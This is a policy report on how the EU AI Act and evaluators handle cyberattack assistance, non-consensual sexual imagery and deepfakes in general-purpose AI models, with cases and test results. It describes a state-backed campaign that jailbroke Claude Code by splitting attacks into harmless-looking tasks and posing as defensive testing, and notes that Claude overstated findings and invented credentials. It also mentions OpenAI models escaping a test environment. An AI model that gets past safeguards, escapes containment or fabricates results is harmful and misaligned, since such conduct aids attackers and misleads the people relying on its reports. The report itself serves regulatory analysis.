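# Regulating misuse capabilities in general-purpose AI models: cyberattack assistance, illegal content and synthetic media

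## General-purpose models, their misuse and the laws that apply

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Many of the abilities that make these models useful can also be misused. A model that repairs insecure software must first recognise the weakness, which an attacker could exploit, and a model that retouches photographs may be able to create fake nudes. Governments have responded by testing what the models can do, placing duties on their developers and banning some products and uses. The European Union has the fullest set of such rules in its AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages.

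The Act treats different kinds of misuse quite differently. Suppose someone in the EU sends three requests to a multimodal model, which works with images, sound and video as well as text. The first is for a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw in software to break into the computer running it. The second is for a sexual image of a real woman who has not consented to it. The third is for a realistic but harmless video of a politician opening a bakery she never visited.

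The AI Act requires a company that develops one of the most capable models to assess how much the model would help an attacker, and to reduce that risk. This duty applies even if nobody ever asks the model for such help. Cyber offence is on the Commission's list of large-scale harms that these companies must address, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The Act does not ban writing exploits, which security professionals need to check their clients' defences.

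For the sexual image, the law targets the output. The Act prohibits companies from marketing a system made to produce such images, or one that will foreseeably produce them and lacks adequate safeguards. It also prohibits organisations from using any system to produce them. Criminal law may also punish the maker.

The bakery video is lawful, and the only duty is to disclose its origin. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the company that provides the AI system must put a machine-readable mark in the file, and an organisation that uses the system to make such a deepfake (realistic AI-made or altered content that would pass for authentic) must tell viewers that AI made or altered it.

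Complying with one of these rules does not satisfy the others. A visible label does not make an unlawful sexual image lawful, and an exploit needs no mark because the European Commission excludes source code from the marking duty. A company could mark every picture its products make without regulators learning whether its model can break into a hospital's network. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus, states that the prohibition on such sexual images should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate or manipulate images.

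### Models, systems and the people around them

The legal definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, requires "significant generality". The model must competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and it must be possible to integrate it into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the company markets the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

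Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act follows recital 97 in describing models as essential components of AI systems, which become systems only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, with its accounts, chat window and filters, is therefore a system, and the GPT model that writes the answers is a component of it. An AI agent, which takes actions such as running commands as well as answering questions, will usually be a system too. The Commission has no separate legal category for agents and applies the rules for both models and systems to them.

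A model's ability to write exploits carries over into every product built on it. The surrounding system can strengthen that ability by supplying tools and time to work, or limit it with filters. The Act also distinguishes models from systems. Its rules on systemic risk bind the companies that develop models, while the ban on sexual images and the disclosure duties apply to systems, so a company that offers both a model and a chatbot has to comply with both sets.

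A bank's staff might use an AI helpdesk assistant that a software firm has built on a model from Anthropic and sells under its own name. Anthropic is the provider of the model because it developed the model and placed it on the market under its own name, and it would be the provider even if it charged nothing. The software firm is the provider of the system (the Act's term for a firm that integrates a model in this way is "downstream provider"). The bank is the deployer because it uses the assistant in its business. Buying licences for its staff does not make the bank a provider, as the European Commission explains, and the bank has no duty to verify that the model complies. The clerk who types the question is a user in the everyday sense, but Article 3 does not define "user". Under the Commission's reading, employees who act on their employer's instructions are not separate deployers.

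People who use AI for private purposes are not deployers either. The European Commission applies this even to a person who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media, as long as the activity is not professional and brings in no regular income. A private individual who asks for the sexual image therefore falls outside the AI Act, however grave the harm, and prosecutors have to rely on criminal law, which the AI Omnibus leaves intact. The Act does apply to the company whose system produced the image. The same individual could also post the bakery video without a label, although the provider's machine-readable mark should still be in the file.

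### Safeguards, jailbreaks and open weights

A safeguard is a measure that stops people from misusing a capability. The AI Omnibus lists examples for sexual images, most of which also apply to other harms. Some change the model itself, such as cleaning the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests. Others work outside the model, such as filters that classify requests and answers, restrictions on use, and systems for detecting abuse. A provider can also limit who gets access to a model. Anthropic released Mythos 5, whose hacking abilities had raised concern, only to a limited number of recipients, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

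A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It gives the user access to abilities the model already had, so a refusal during a test is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, and testers have to examine capability and safeguards separately. Under the AI Omnibus, whether a provider's safeguards against prohibited sexual material are adequate depends partly on how well they withstand reasonably foreseeable circumvention, at least where the circumvention needs no significant technical modification. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

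This is much easier for a company that keeps the model on its own servers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A person who runs a downloaded copy avoids the provider's filters and account checks, and can often weaken the model's trained refusals with a little more training. The provider cannot see what happens on that person's machine and has no practical way to recall the copy. The AI Omnibus partly accounts for this difference by requiring only that corrective measures be reasonable for the system concerned, including its "release and distribution strategy". It does not specify what a company could reasonably do about copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

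"Open-weight" is a broader term than the Act's open-source category. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider is exempt from some documentation duties only if the model's licence is free and open-source, allowing access, use, modification and distribution, and its weights, architecture and usage information are all public. A downloadable model with a restrictive licence would not qualify. The exemption also excludes models with systemic risk, so developers of the most capable models have the full set of duties however they release them.

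### The layers of the AI Act

The best-known part of the Act sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits certain practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as law enforcement or border control, requires some other systems to disclose that AI is in use, and places no obligations on the rest. The high-risk rules apply to particular fields of use, and regulators can learn little from them about what a general-purpose model could do for a criminal. The Omnibus has also postponed these rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, and a single company can easily be subject to several of these sets of rules at once.

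Most of the prohibitions in Article 5 cover practices outside this report's subject, such as social scoring, but the Omnibus added a ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. This is the only layer that can ban a product because of the content it produces.

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform firms that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties do not restrict what the model can do. However, under the European Commission text, the documentation must include the results of the model's evaluation, which gives officials a way to obtain a developer's own test results.

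Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models (the Act presumes such capability above a set amount of training computation). Their providers must notify the Commission, a duty that the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists alongside risk assessment and incident reporting. The wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page requires them to

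- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the whole Union;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The last item concerns attacks on the model, above all theft of the weights. It does not directly address attacks that somebody carries out with the model's help, but the two are connected because someone who steals the weights is in much the same position as someone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

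Article 55 is short and leaves much of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter covers how to run the evaluations and what level of risk is tolerable. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate means of complying with their mandatory duties. A separate voluntary code covers the marking and labelling of AI content under Article 50, which contains the transparency duties, including the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

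The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply to newly marketed models on 2 August 2025, while providers of models already on the market were given until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in its WSGR Data Advisor that nobody could enforce these duties for the first year. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained its powers over model providers, including fines and access to models for evaluation, and the transparency duties of Article 50 took effect. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with providers and to use its formal powers only when talks are not enough.

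The prohibition on systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images began to apply on 2 December 2026. The other prohibitions date from February 2025. The AI Omnibus also gave providers of generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 a four-month grace period, which ended on the same day in December. Those providers must now mark their systems' output, like other providers.

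### The official bodies

The AI Office is the European Commission department that supervises providers of general-purpose models, and its acts are legally the Commission's own. It also oversees some AI systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most of the rest.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, contributes technical expertise but does not enforce the AI Act. In September 2026 it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for cyber risk, as Gouin-Peyrot (2026) reported in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. Access to Mythos 5 had taken three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

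The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, but does not license them. Its nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, which evaluates models under agreements with their developers.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), a signals-intelligence service that also protects classified government networks, helps test AI models when the work requires secret information. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 instructed it to develop classified tests of models' offensive cyber abilities. Such tests can directly help defence. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, reports that a US official disclosed that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified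 government systems during a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers play the attacker. The report does not establish which agency ran the exercise.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, combines roles that other countries divide. It assesses many public generative AI services before launch and writes rules on what content they may produce and how providers must label it.

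## What it means for a model to support a cyberattack

A misuse capability is something a model can do that would materially help a person who wants to cause harm. For cyberattacks, regulators are concerned with abilities such as finding a mistake in a particular product and writing the program that takes over the computers running it. General knowledge of security doesn't qualify. For example, most models can explain why a program that fails to check the length of its input may let an intruder in, but that explanation is available in any textbook.

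How much of a cyberattack a model can carry out depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built an elaborate scaffold around a very small model, and together they found all nine weaknesses in a test program. Without the hand-made parts of the scaffold, the same model triggered none of the nine and pointed to the right line of code for only two. A finding that a model can or cannot carry out an attack is therefore incomplete unless it describes the tools the model had.

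Capability also differs from propensity, which is what a model tends to do unasked. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice for models with systemic risk, lists offensive cyber skill as a capability. It lists tendencies to use capabilities harmfully or to act without regard for legal duties as propensities. A model may be able to break into a network but do so only when asked, or it may enter systems without permission but lack the skill to do much there.

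Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, is a separate risk in the chapter. When a model supports an ordinary cyberattack, it does what its user wants. Both risks can involve the same skills, as when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in July 2026 and reached another company's systems. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, blame that incident on people's poor containment of the models and reject the popular description of models "going rogue".

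Finally, a capability can exist without any harm having occurred. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had for the first time caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The criminals planned a mass attack, but their own errors probably interfered, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented it. The attack may have had no victims, yet a model had apparently helped to find and exploit an unknown flaw. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) explains that Google inferred the use of AI from the code's over-explanatory comments and invented severity rating. That is good circumstantial evidence, but it does not show how much the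 model contributed.

### "Cyber offence" in the Code of Practice

The chapter defines cyber offence as "risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". A model can create such a risk by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by significantly increasing the impact attackers could achieve. Its examples are automatically finding flaws, writing exploits, using them in operations and scaling up attacks.

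The word "enabling" means that a model can qualify even if nobody has carried out an attack. Because of the "or", a model would qualify if it turned beginners into competent intruders but was useless to experts, or if it helped only experts to do more damage.

Scale and sophistication are harder to apply. On a literal reading an attack must have both, which would exclude a flood of crude scam emails as well as a sophisticated break-in at one small firm. AI also makes "sophisticated" ambiguous. Anthropic described an espionage campaign it stopped in 2025 as highly sophisticated, although the attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools and the novelty was in how they coordinated them. Under the European Commission text, signatories are to resolve doubts in good faith by considering the probability and severity of harm. That favours counting well-coordinated attacks that use simple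 tools, especially since AI makes this kind of attack the easiest to multiply.

The definition sets no numerical threshold for "significantly" and does not specify what to compare the model with when judging "lowering" and "increasing". Elsewhere, the chapter partly addresses the comparison by repeating the Act's condition that a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models. If a much weaker model already creates the same risk, it is hard to call that risk specific to the most capable ones.

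### Uplift and the choice of baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the tools already available. What the same person could achieve without the model is the baseline. A simple way to put uplift into money is:

added expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × rise in the chance of success × loss per success

Suppose that 1,000 attackers make one attempt each and that every success costs the victim €200,000. Without AI, 0.5% of attempts succeed, which means five successes and €1 million in losses. If a new model raises the rate to 2%, there are 20 successes and €4 million in losses, so the model adds €3 million. But if a free model already raises the rate to 1.8%, the same attackers would have 18 successes without the new model, which adds only two more, or €0.4 million in losses.

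Two regulators could disagree about whether to allow this model even if they agree on every fact about it and the attackers, and both refuse to accept more than €1 million of added harm. One compares the model with a world without AI, finds €3 million of added harm and demands stronger safeguards. The other compares it with the free model and allows it as it is.

The second regulator better estimates what withholding the model would prevent, because the attackers would use the free one instead. But a baseline that moves with every release can hide a large total increase. Five successive models that each raised the success rate by 0.3 percentage points would add €0.6 million each, and all five would pass despite adding €3 million together. It also matters whether attackers will keep their access to the free model. They will if it is open-weight, but a company that hosts a free model could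 strengthen its safeguards and lower the baseline again.

The Code lets a provider skip or shorten parts of its risk assessment if its model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model", judged by benchmark scores, foreseeable attack scenarios and known differences between the two. The reference model must either predate the Code or have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result. This should limit how much risk can build up through small increases from one model to the next, although providers may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.

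Companies have made different choices, as a comparison of their published thresholds by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, makes clear. These four thresholds come from frameworks published by January 2026:

| Company | Attacker whom the model helps | What the help is measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive work | Other publicly available research or tools |
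| Magic | A malicious expert | The expert's previous costs, which must fall at least tenfold |
| Meta | Not specified | The price of similar services on the black market, or the time needed |
| Microsoft ("high" level) | Low to medium skill | Not specified |

A model that saves experts a lot of money might cross Magic's threshold but do little for Amazon's moderately skilled attacker. Jackson and colleagues also criticise thresholds that rest on capability benchmarks alone. A benchmark may help to estimate one term in the formula, the chance of success, but not how many people will try or how much each victim will lose.

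Baselines can differ even within one company. In its reports on misuse, Anthropic defines uplift as the harm caused with AI compared with the harm caused without it. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, described by Riegler and colleagues, gives a score of zero if a publicly available tool can produce an equivalent result in reasonable time, with an equivalent scaffold and no extra expert help. This second baseline was at issue in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models because of a US export-control order reportedly prompted by a jailbreak. The company objected that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

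The formula also assumes that the model changes only the chance of success. If attackers can automate their work, they will make more attempts, and the estimate has to compare total losses with and without the model. Ten attempts by each of the 1,000 attackers, at the old success rate of 0.5%, would produce 50 successes and €10 million in losses. That is €9 million more than before, even though the model has not made any attempt more likely to succeed. This is a realistic concern because attempts are cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government estimate of about £65 for a full attempt at a simulated company network. A model that draws in new attackers would have a similar effect.

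### The same skills in attack and defence

A request to find and patch a flaw may look the same from a defender or an attacker. The jailbreak behind the June order reportedly asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws. Whether the answer helps an attacker depends on whose software it is and whether the owner can install the fix before someone else uses the flaw. The capability belongs in a risk assessment either way, because an attacker can use it on software that others have not yet patched.

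A model can go further by writing a short program that triggers a flaw, proving that the flaw is real. Software makers receive many false reports, so such a program helps them confirm that a report is genuine, but it also gives an attacker a head start. Crashing a program in a laboratory is much easier than gaining reliable control of a well-defended computer, so a model that can only cause crashes offers less uplift.

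Writing a phishing template is a weak example of supporting a cyberattack. A company may want a fake password-reset email to train its staff, and a criminal can find plenty of examples elsewhere. One template would hardly amount to cyber offence in the Code's sense. A system that researches the targets, sets up the websites, sends the emails and collects the stolen accounts is a stronger example, because it removes work that used to limit the size of a campaign.

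Running an attack end to end is the clearest misuse capability, but companies also lawfully order break-ins to test their own defences. These tests are lawful because the system's owner has given permission, which a model usually cannot verify. A definition based on capability has to include all four cases to some degree and leave who may use the model, and for what, to the safeguards.

Many in the industry draw a more optimistic conclusion from this overlap. Anthropic argues in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that the abilities the attackers misused are also crucial for defence, and gives this as its reason for continuing to develop and release such models. If criminals can obtain similar abilities elsewhere, restricting these models may mostly hurt defenders who obey the rules.

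The argument shows that removing the capability would have a drawback, but not that attackers and defenders benefit equally. That depends on who gets access first, how many attempts their resources allow and how fast defenders can act on what they learn. A software maker has the advantage of being able to search its own code before release. Once the product is in use, the maker has to write a patch and thousands of customers have to install it, while an attacker needs only one customer who hasn't installed it.

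*Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on a study by the company's threat researchers, describes a case in which a defender's discovery also helped attackers. An autonomous AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more joined within a week. The researchers think hackers may now find it easier to have AI compare a product before and after a patch, and work out what the patch fixed, than to look for unknown flaws.

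Patching faster can be expensive and disruptive. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had found, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), and a series of outages at large organisations in November 2026 suggested that hurried patches were breaking things. So it can make sense for regulators to give defenders a head start with a model, even if they accept that attack and defence use the same skills.

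### Misuse on record

The best-documented case is still the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. The company attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. It told the model that the work was defensive testing for legitimate security firms.

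Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one sequence the model worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries, so the attackers had to check its claims.

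The 80 to 90% figure describes how the group divided the labour and does not measure uplift. A state-sponsored group presumably had skilled people who could have attacked some of these targets without Claude, and Anthropic does not estimate how many intrusions they would have managed. The campaign is better evidence that AI lets a small team make more attempts than that it makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

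Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, also describes attackers with far fewer resources. A lone French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist broke into at least four sites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some of which revealed people's political opinions. This case is much stronger evidence that models lower the barriers to cyberattacks, although it does not show how many others tried and failed.

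In two cases, AI agents mainly made attackers faster. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In the same operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. In the other case, Russian-speaking spies, whom Anthropic links to a known state group, had agents check whether security products detected their malware and rebuild it until it was no longer detected.

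A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran agents that searched network equipment for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. This makes Woodward and Rogoyski's view from August 2026 partly out of date. They wrote that AI was scaling up attacks on familiar weaknesses and did not yet create access where basic security was sound, which may still be true of most attacks.

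Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it sees only what people do with its own models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Most were preparing for attacks, with 69% developing tools such as malware and only 6.5% using the model to move from one computer to another inside a network. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, which may partly reflect better detection. Technical skill was a poor predictor of the rest of an account's risk score.

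Guru and colleagues calculate the score by adding points for the threat posed by the actor, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact, so an account can score highly without a known victim. The score differs from expected harm, which is the product of the factors in the formula above and is zero if no attempt takes place. Adding makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate first, but a rise in the score does not mean that losses have risen.

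### Many more known flaws, a steady share exploited

KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November. By another count, 48,150 were published in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the firm is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws. If every newly published flaw gave criminals a new opportunity, exploitation should have surged too.

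So far, exploitation has not kept pace with the publication of new security flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares the number of flaws that VulnCheck newly identified as exploited with the number published in the same period. The ratio fell from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, and was still about 1.4% in November. Of 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Garrity concludes that the danger has been real but modest and that better models are, for now, more likely to help defenders.

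Even if the share of published flaws that attackers exploit stays steady, the number exploited rises as more flaws are published. VulnCheck recorded 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. The median time between publication and known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Greig reports that Google, which counts far fewer cases, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

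The percentage is also unreliable because its denominator, the number of published vulnerabilities, can rise without software becoming any less secure. More organisations may now issue the official identifiers, which increases the number published. For this reason, Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of vulnerabilities, does not divide the number exploited by the number published. Evidence of exploitation often arrives months or years late, so the figures for 2026 will probably rise.

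A count of exploited software flaws is a limited way to judge AI models, mainly because many attacks do not need a flaw. Most of the intrusions that Anthropic traced to suspected ShinyHunters affiliates began with compromised credentials, such as passwords and access tokens. When an attacker logs in with a stolen password, the count does not rise, even if a model then does all the work of finding and copying the data.

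## Testing a model's ability to attack computer systems

Statistics on real attacks arrive late and rarely show what a model contributed, so regulators also need direct tests, in which evaluators have a model attack a target in a laboratory and record how far it gets. AISI's hardest test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI reported the first completion of a much easier test, a small and weakly defended network, as recently as April 2026.

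Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model does about as well on three new ranges as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Neither model completed the hardest range. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks, and it thinks this has broadly held. This lag is how long regulators have before anyone can use a given ability without the developer's safeguards.

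### From written questions to trials with people

The cheapest test is a set of multiple-choice questions about topics such as network protocols and common programming errors, which a program can mark. If each question has four options, a model that picks at random scores about 25%, so a score of 40% corresponds to answering a fifth of the questions reliably and picking at random on the rest. A very low score is fairly good evidence that a model can't carry out an attack. But a model may describe a type of flaw correctly and still be unable to exploit one, so a high score is weak evidence that it can carry out an attack.

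In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Scoring takes little judgment because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). AISI's next report, which Riegler and colleagues cite, puts Mythos Preview at 68.6% on expert-level tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4%. Because Mythos Preview's own score differs by about four points between the two reports, a difference of a few points between two models means little.

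Some evaluators use these tasks as a proxy for uplift. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, does so because each task corresponds to a skill that an attacker needs. The models tested, all available by January 2026, solved the easier tasks quickly but failed those that required long planning. They were poor at correcting their own errors, so they tended to succeed on the first try or not at all. These results are only indirect evidence about uplift, because no person takes part, which leaves no baseline for what someone could do without the model, and because each task ends before a real attacker's work would be finished.

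Exploit-development benchmarks test whether a model can write a program that exploits a known flaw in real software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, but models also get credit for reaching earlier stages.

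Such benchmarks become outdated quickly. In July 2026 the best closed models achieved full code execution on about 20 of the 41 flaws. A few weeks later GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, as Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI then used a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, on which the same model scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have achieved its perfect score partly by remembering the older flaws and their published exploits from its training data. A regulator's impression of the model would depend heavily on which score they saw.

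A cyber range tests whether a model can put these skills together. The model starts on one computer and must get through a simulated network to a goal such as the main administrator's account. It has to plan, keep track of what it has found and recover when something fails. PACEbench is also meant to cover whole attacks, from reconnaissance to the final action, including how a model copes with defences. Liu and colleagues have expanded it to 32 environments in four scenarios.

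None of these tests measures uplift directly, because no person uses the model in them. To measure it, researchers would have to divide people of similar skill at random into two groups, give both the same target and the usual tools, and let only one group use the model. Suppose that 5 of 20 people succeed without the model and 10 of 20 with it. The success rate has doubled, but even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one trial in five. For an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling from 25% to 50%, the researchers would need nearly 60 people in each group. The developer may replace the model before they finish recruiting and testing that many people. The volunteers are also unlikely to be as experienced or as motivated as professional criminals.

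### Zero Energy from set-up to score

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy network with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zorz explains that the network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research and has three separately administered parts, for corporate, management and research computers. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, security software on the machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

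AISI planted a route for the model to find on its earlier ranges, so it knew the task was possible. Zero Energy has no planted route, so if every model had failed, AISI could not have been sure whether the models lacked the skill or there was no way in.

Each run started on a computer that had standard security-testing tools and a connection to the network, but no account on the company's systems. AISI used versions of the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so that it would not mistake a refusal for inability. The goal was to gain administrative control of the research computers by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave the model this objective and no hints. The model then worked in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing its next step.

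AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. Ten months earlier, the models in the Shanghai study mostly could not recover from a failed attempt.

A run counts as a success if the model reaches the goal. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The second figure leaves out unfinished runs, which would be closer to failures if they ran out of time but uninformative about the model if a technical fault stopped them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes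 and cost about $50.

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical", a risk tier that OpenAI defines partly by the ability to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. There are good reasons for caution about the word "hardened" here, most of which AISI gives itself:

- Nobody was defending the network. The security software ran automatically, but neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion.
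- A configuration error in the range's router let the model reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
- One of Windows' own protections was off, because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

The first three made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. The effect of the last is less clear. Many real networks contain old, forgotten systems that help an intruder, and Zero Energy had none. AISI also expects that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human steering the model could improve the results.

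AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but its test design supports a cautious inference about beginners. The model received only an objective, so a person with no hacking skill who had the same model, scaffold and network access could presumably have got the same result by typing the same instruction. That person would have had almost no chance of succeeding on that network without the model, so the uplift is close to the model's whole success rate. We can infer less about experts, who might have found a way in without the model.

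Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, obtained a different result in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be correct, because evaluators have no common standard for calling a target hardened, and the tests may have differed in the time allowed or the scaffolds used.

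The comparison also shows why evaluators need long tasks. In Irregular's short challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. On Zero Energy, however, one of these models succeeded in every completed run and the other in none. Short tasks can't reveal such a difference when both models can do nearly all of them.

### The 32-step network and the limits of ten runs

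"The Last Ones," an older AISI range, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps across all ten runs, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The seven unfinished runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, a little over halfway.

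Only weeks earlier, the NCSC had published an account, summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski, of models' progress in attacking a simulated company network. Over 18 months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. The best model of early 2026 managed nearly six times as many steps as the best model 18 months before. The £65 per attempt mentioned earlier comes from this account. No public model had finished the attack. The models did badly at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at managing several processes at once.

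The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI, published on 23 July 2026, combined two kinds of test. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, scored 32% on ExploitBench, where the previous best open-weight model had scored 24%. It did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, so its score came entirely from earlier stages. On the 32-step network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed 1 of 10 runs, while the strongest closed models completed 6 or 7. The evaluators had disabled the closed models' system-level safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got the same performance from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

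All these range results rest on ten runs each, which is very few. Models choose their output partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point can go quite differently, and a model that completed 3 of 10 might complete 1 or 5 of the next 10. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For k successes in n runs, its two ends are

(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

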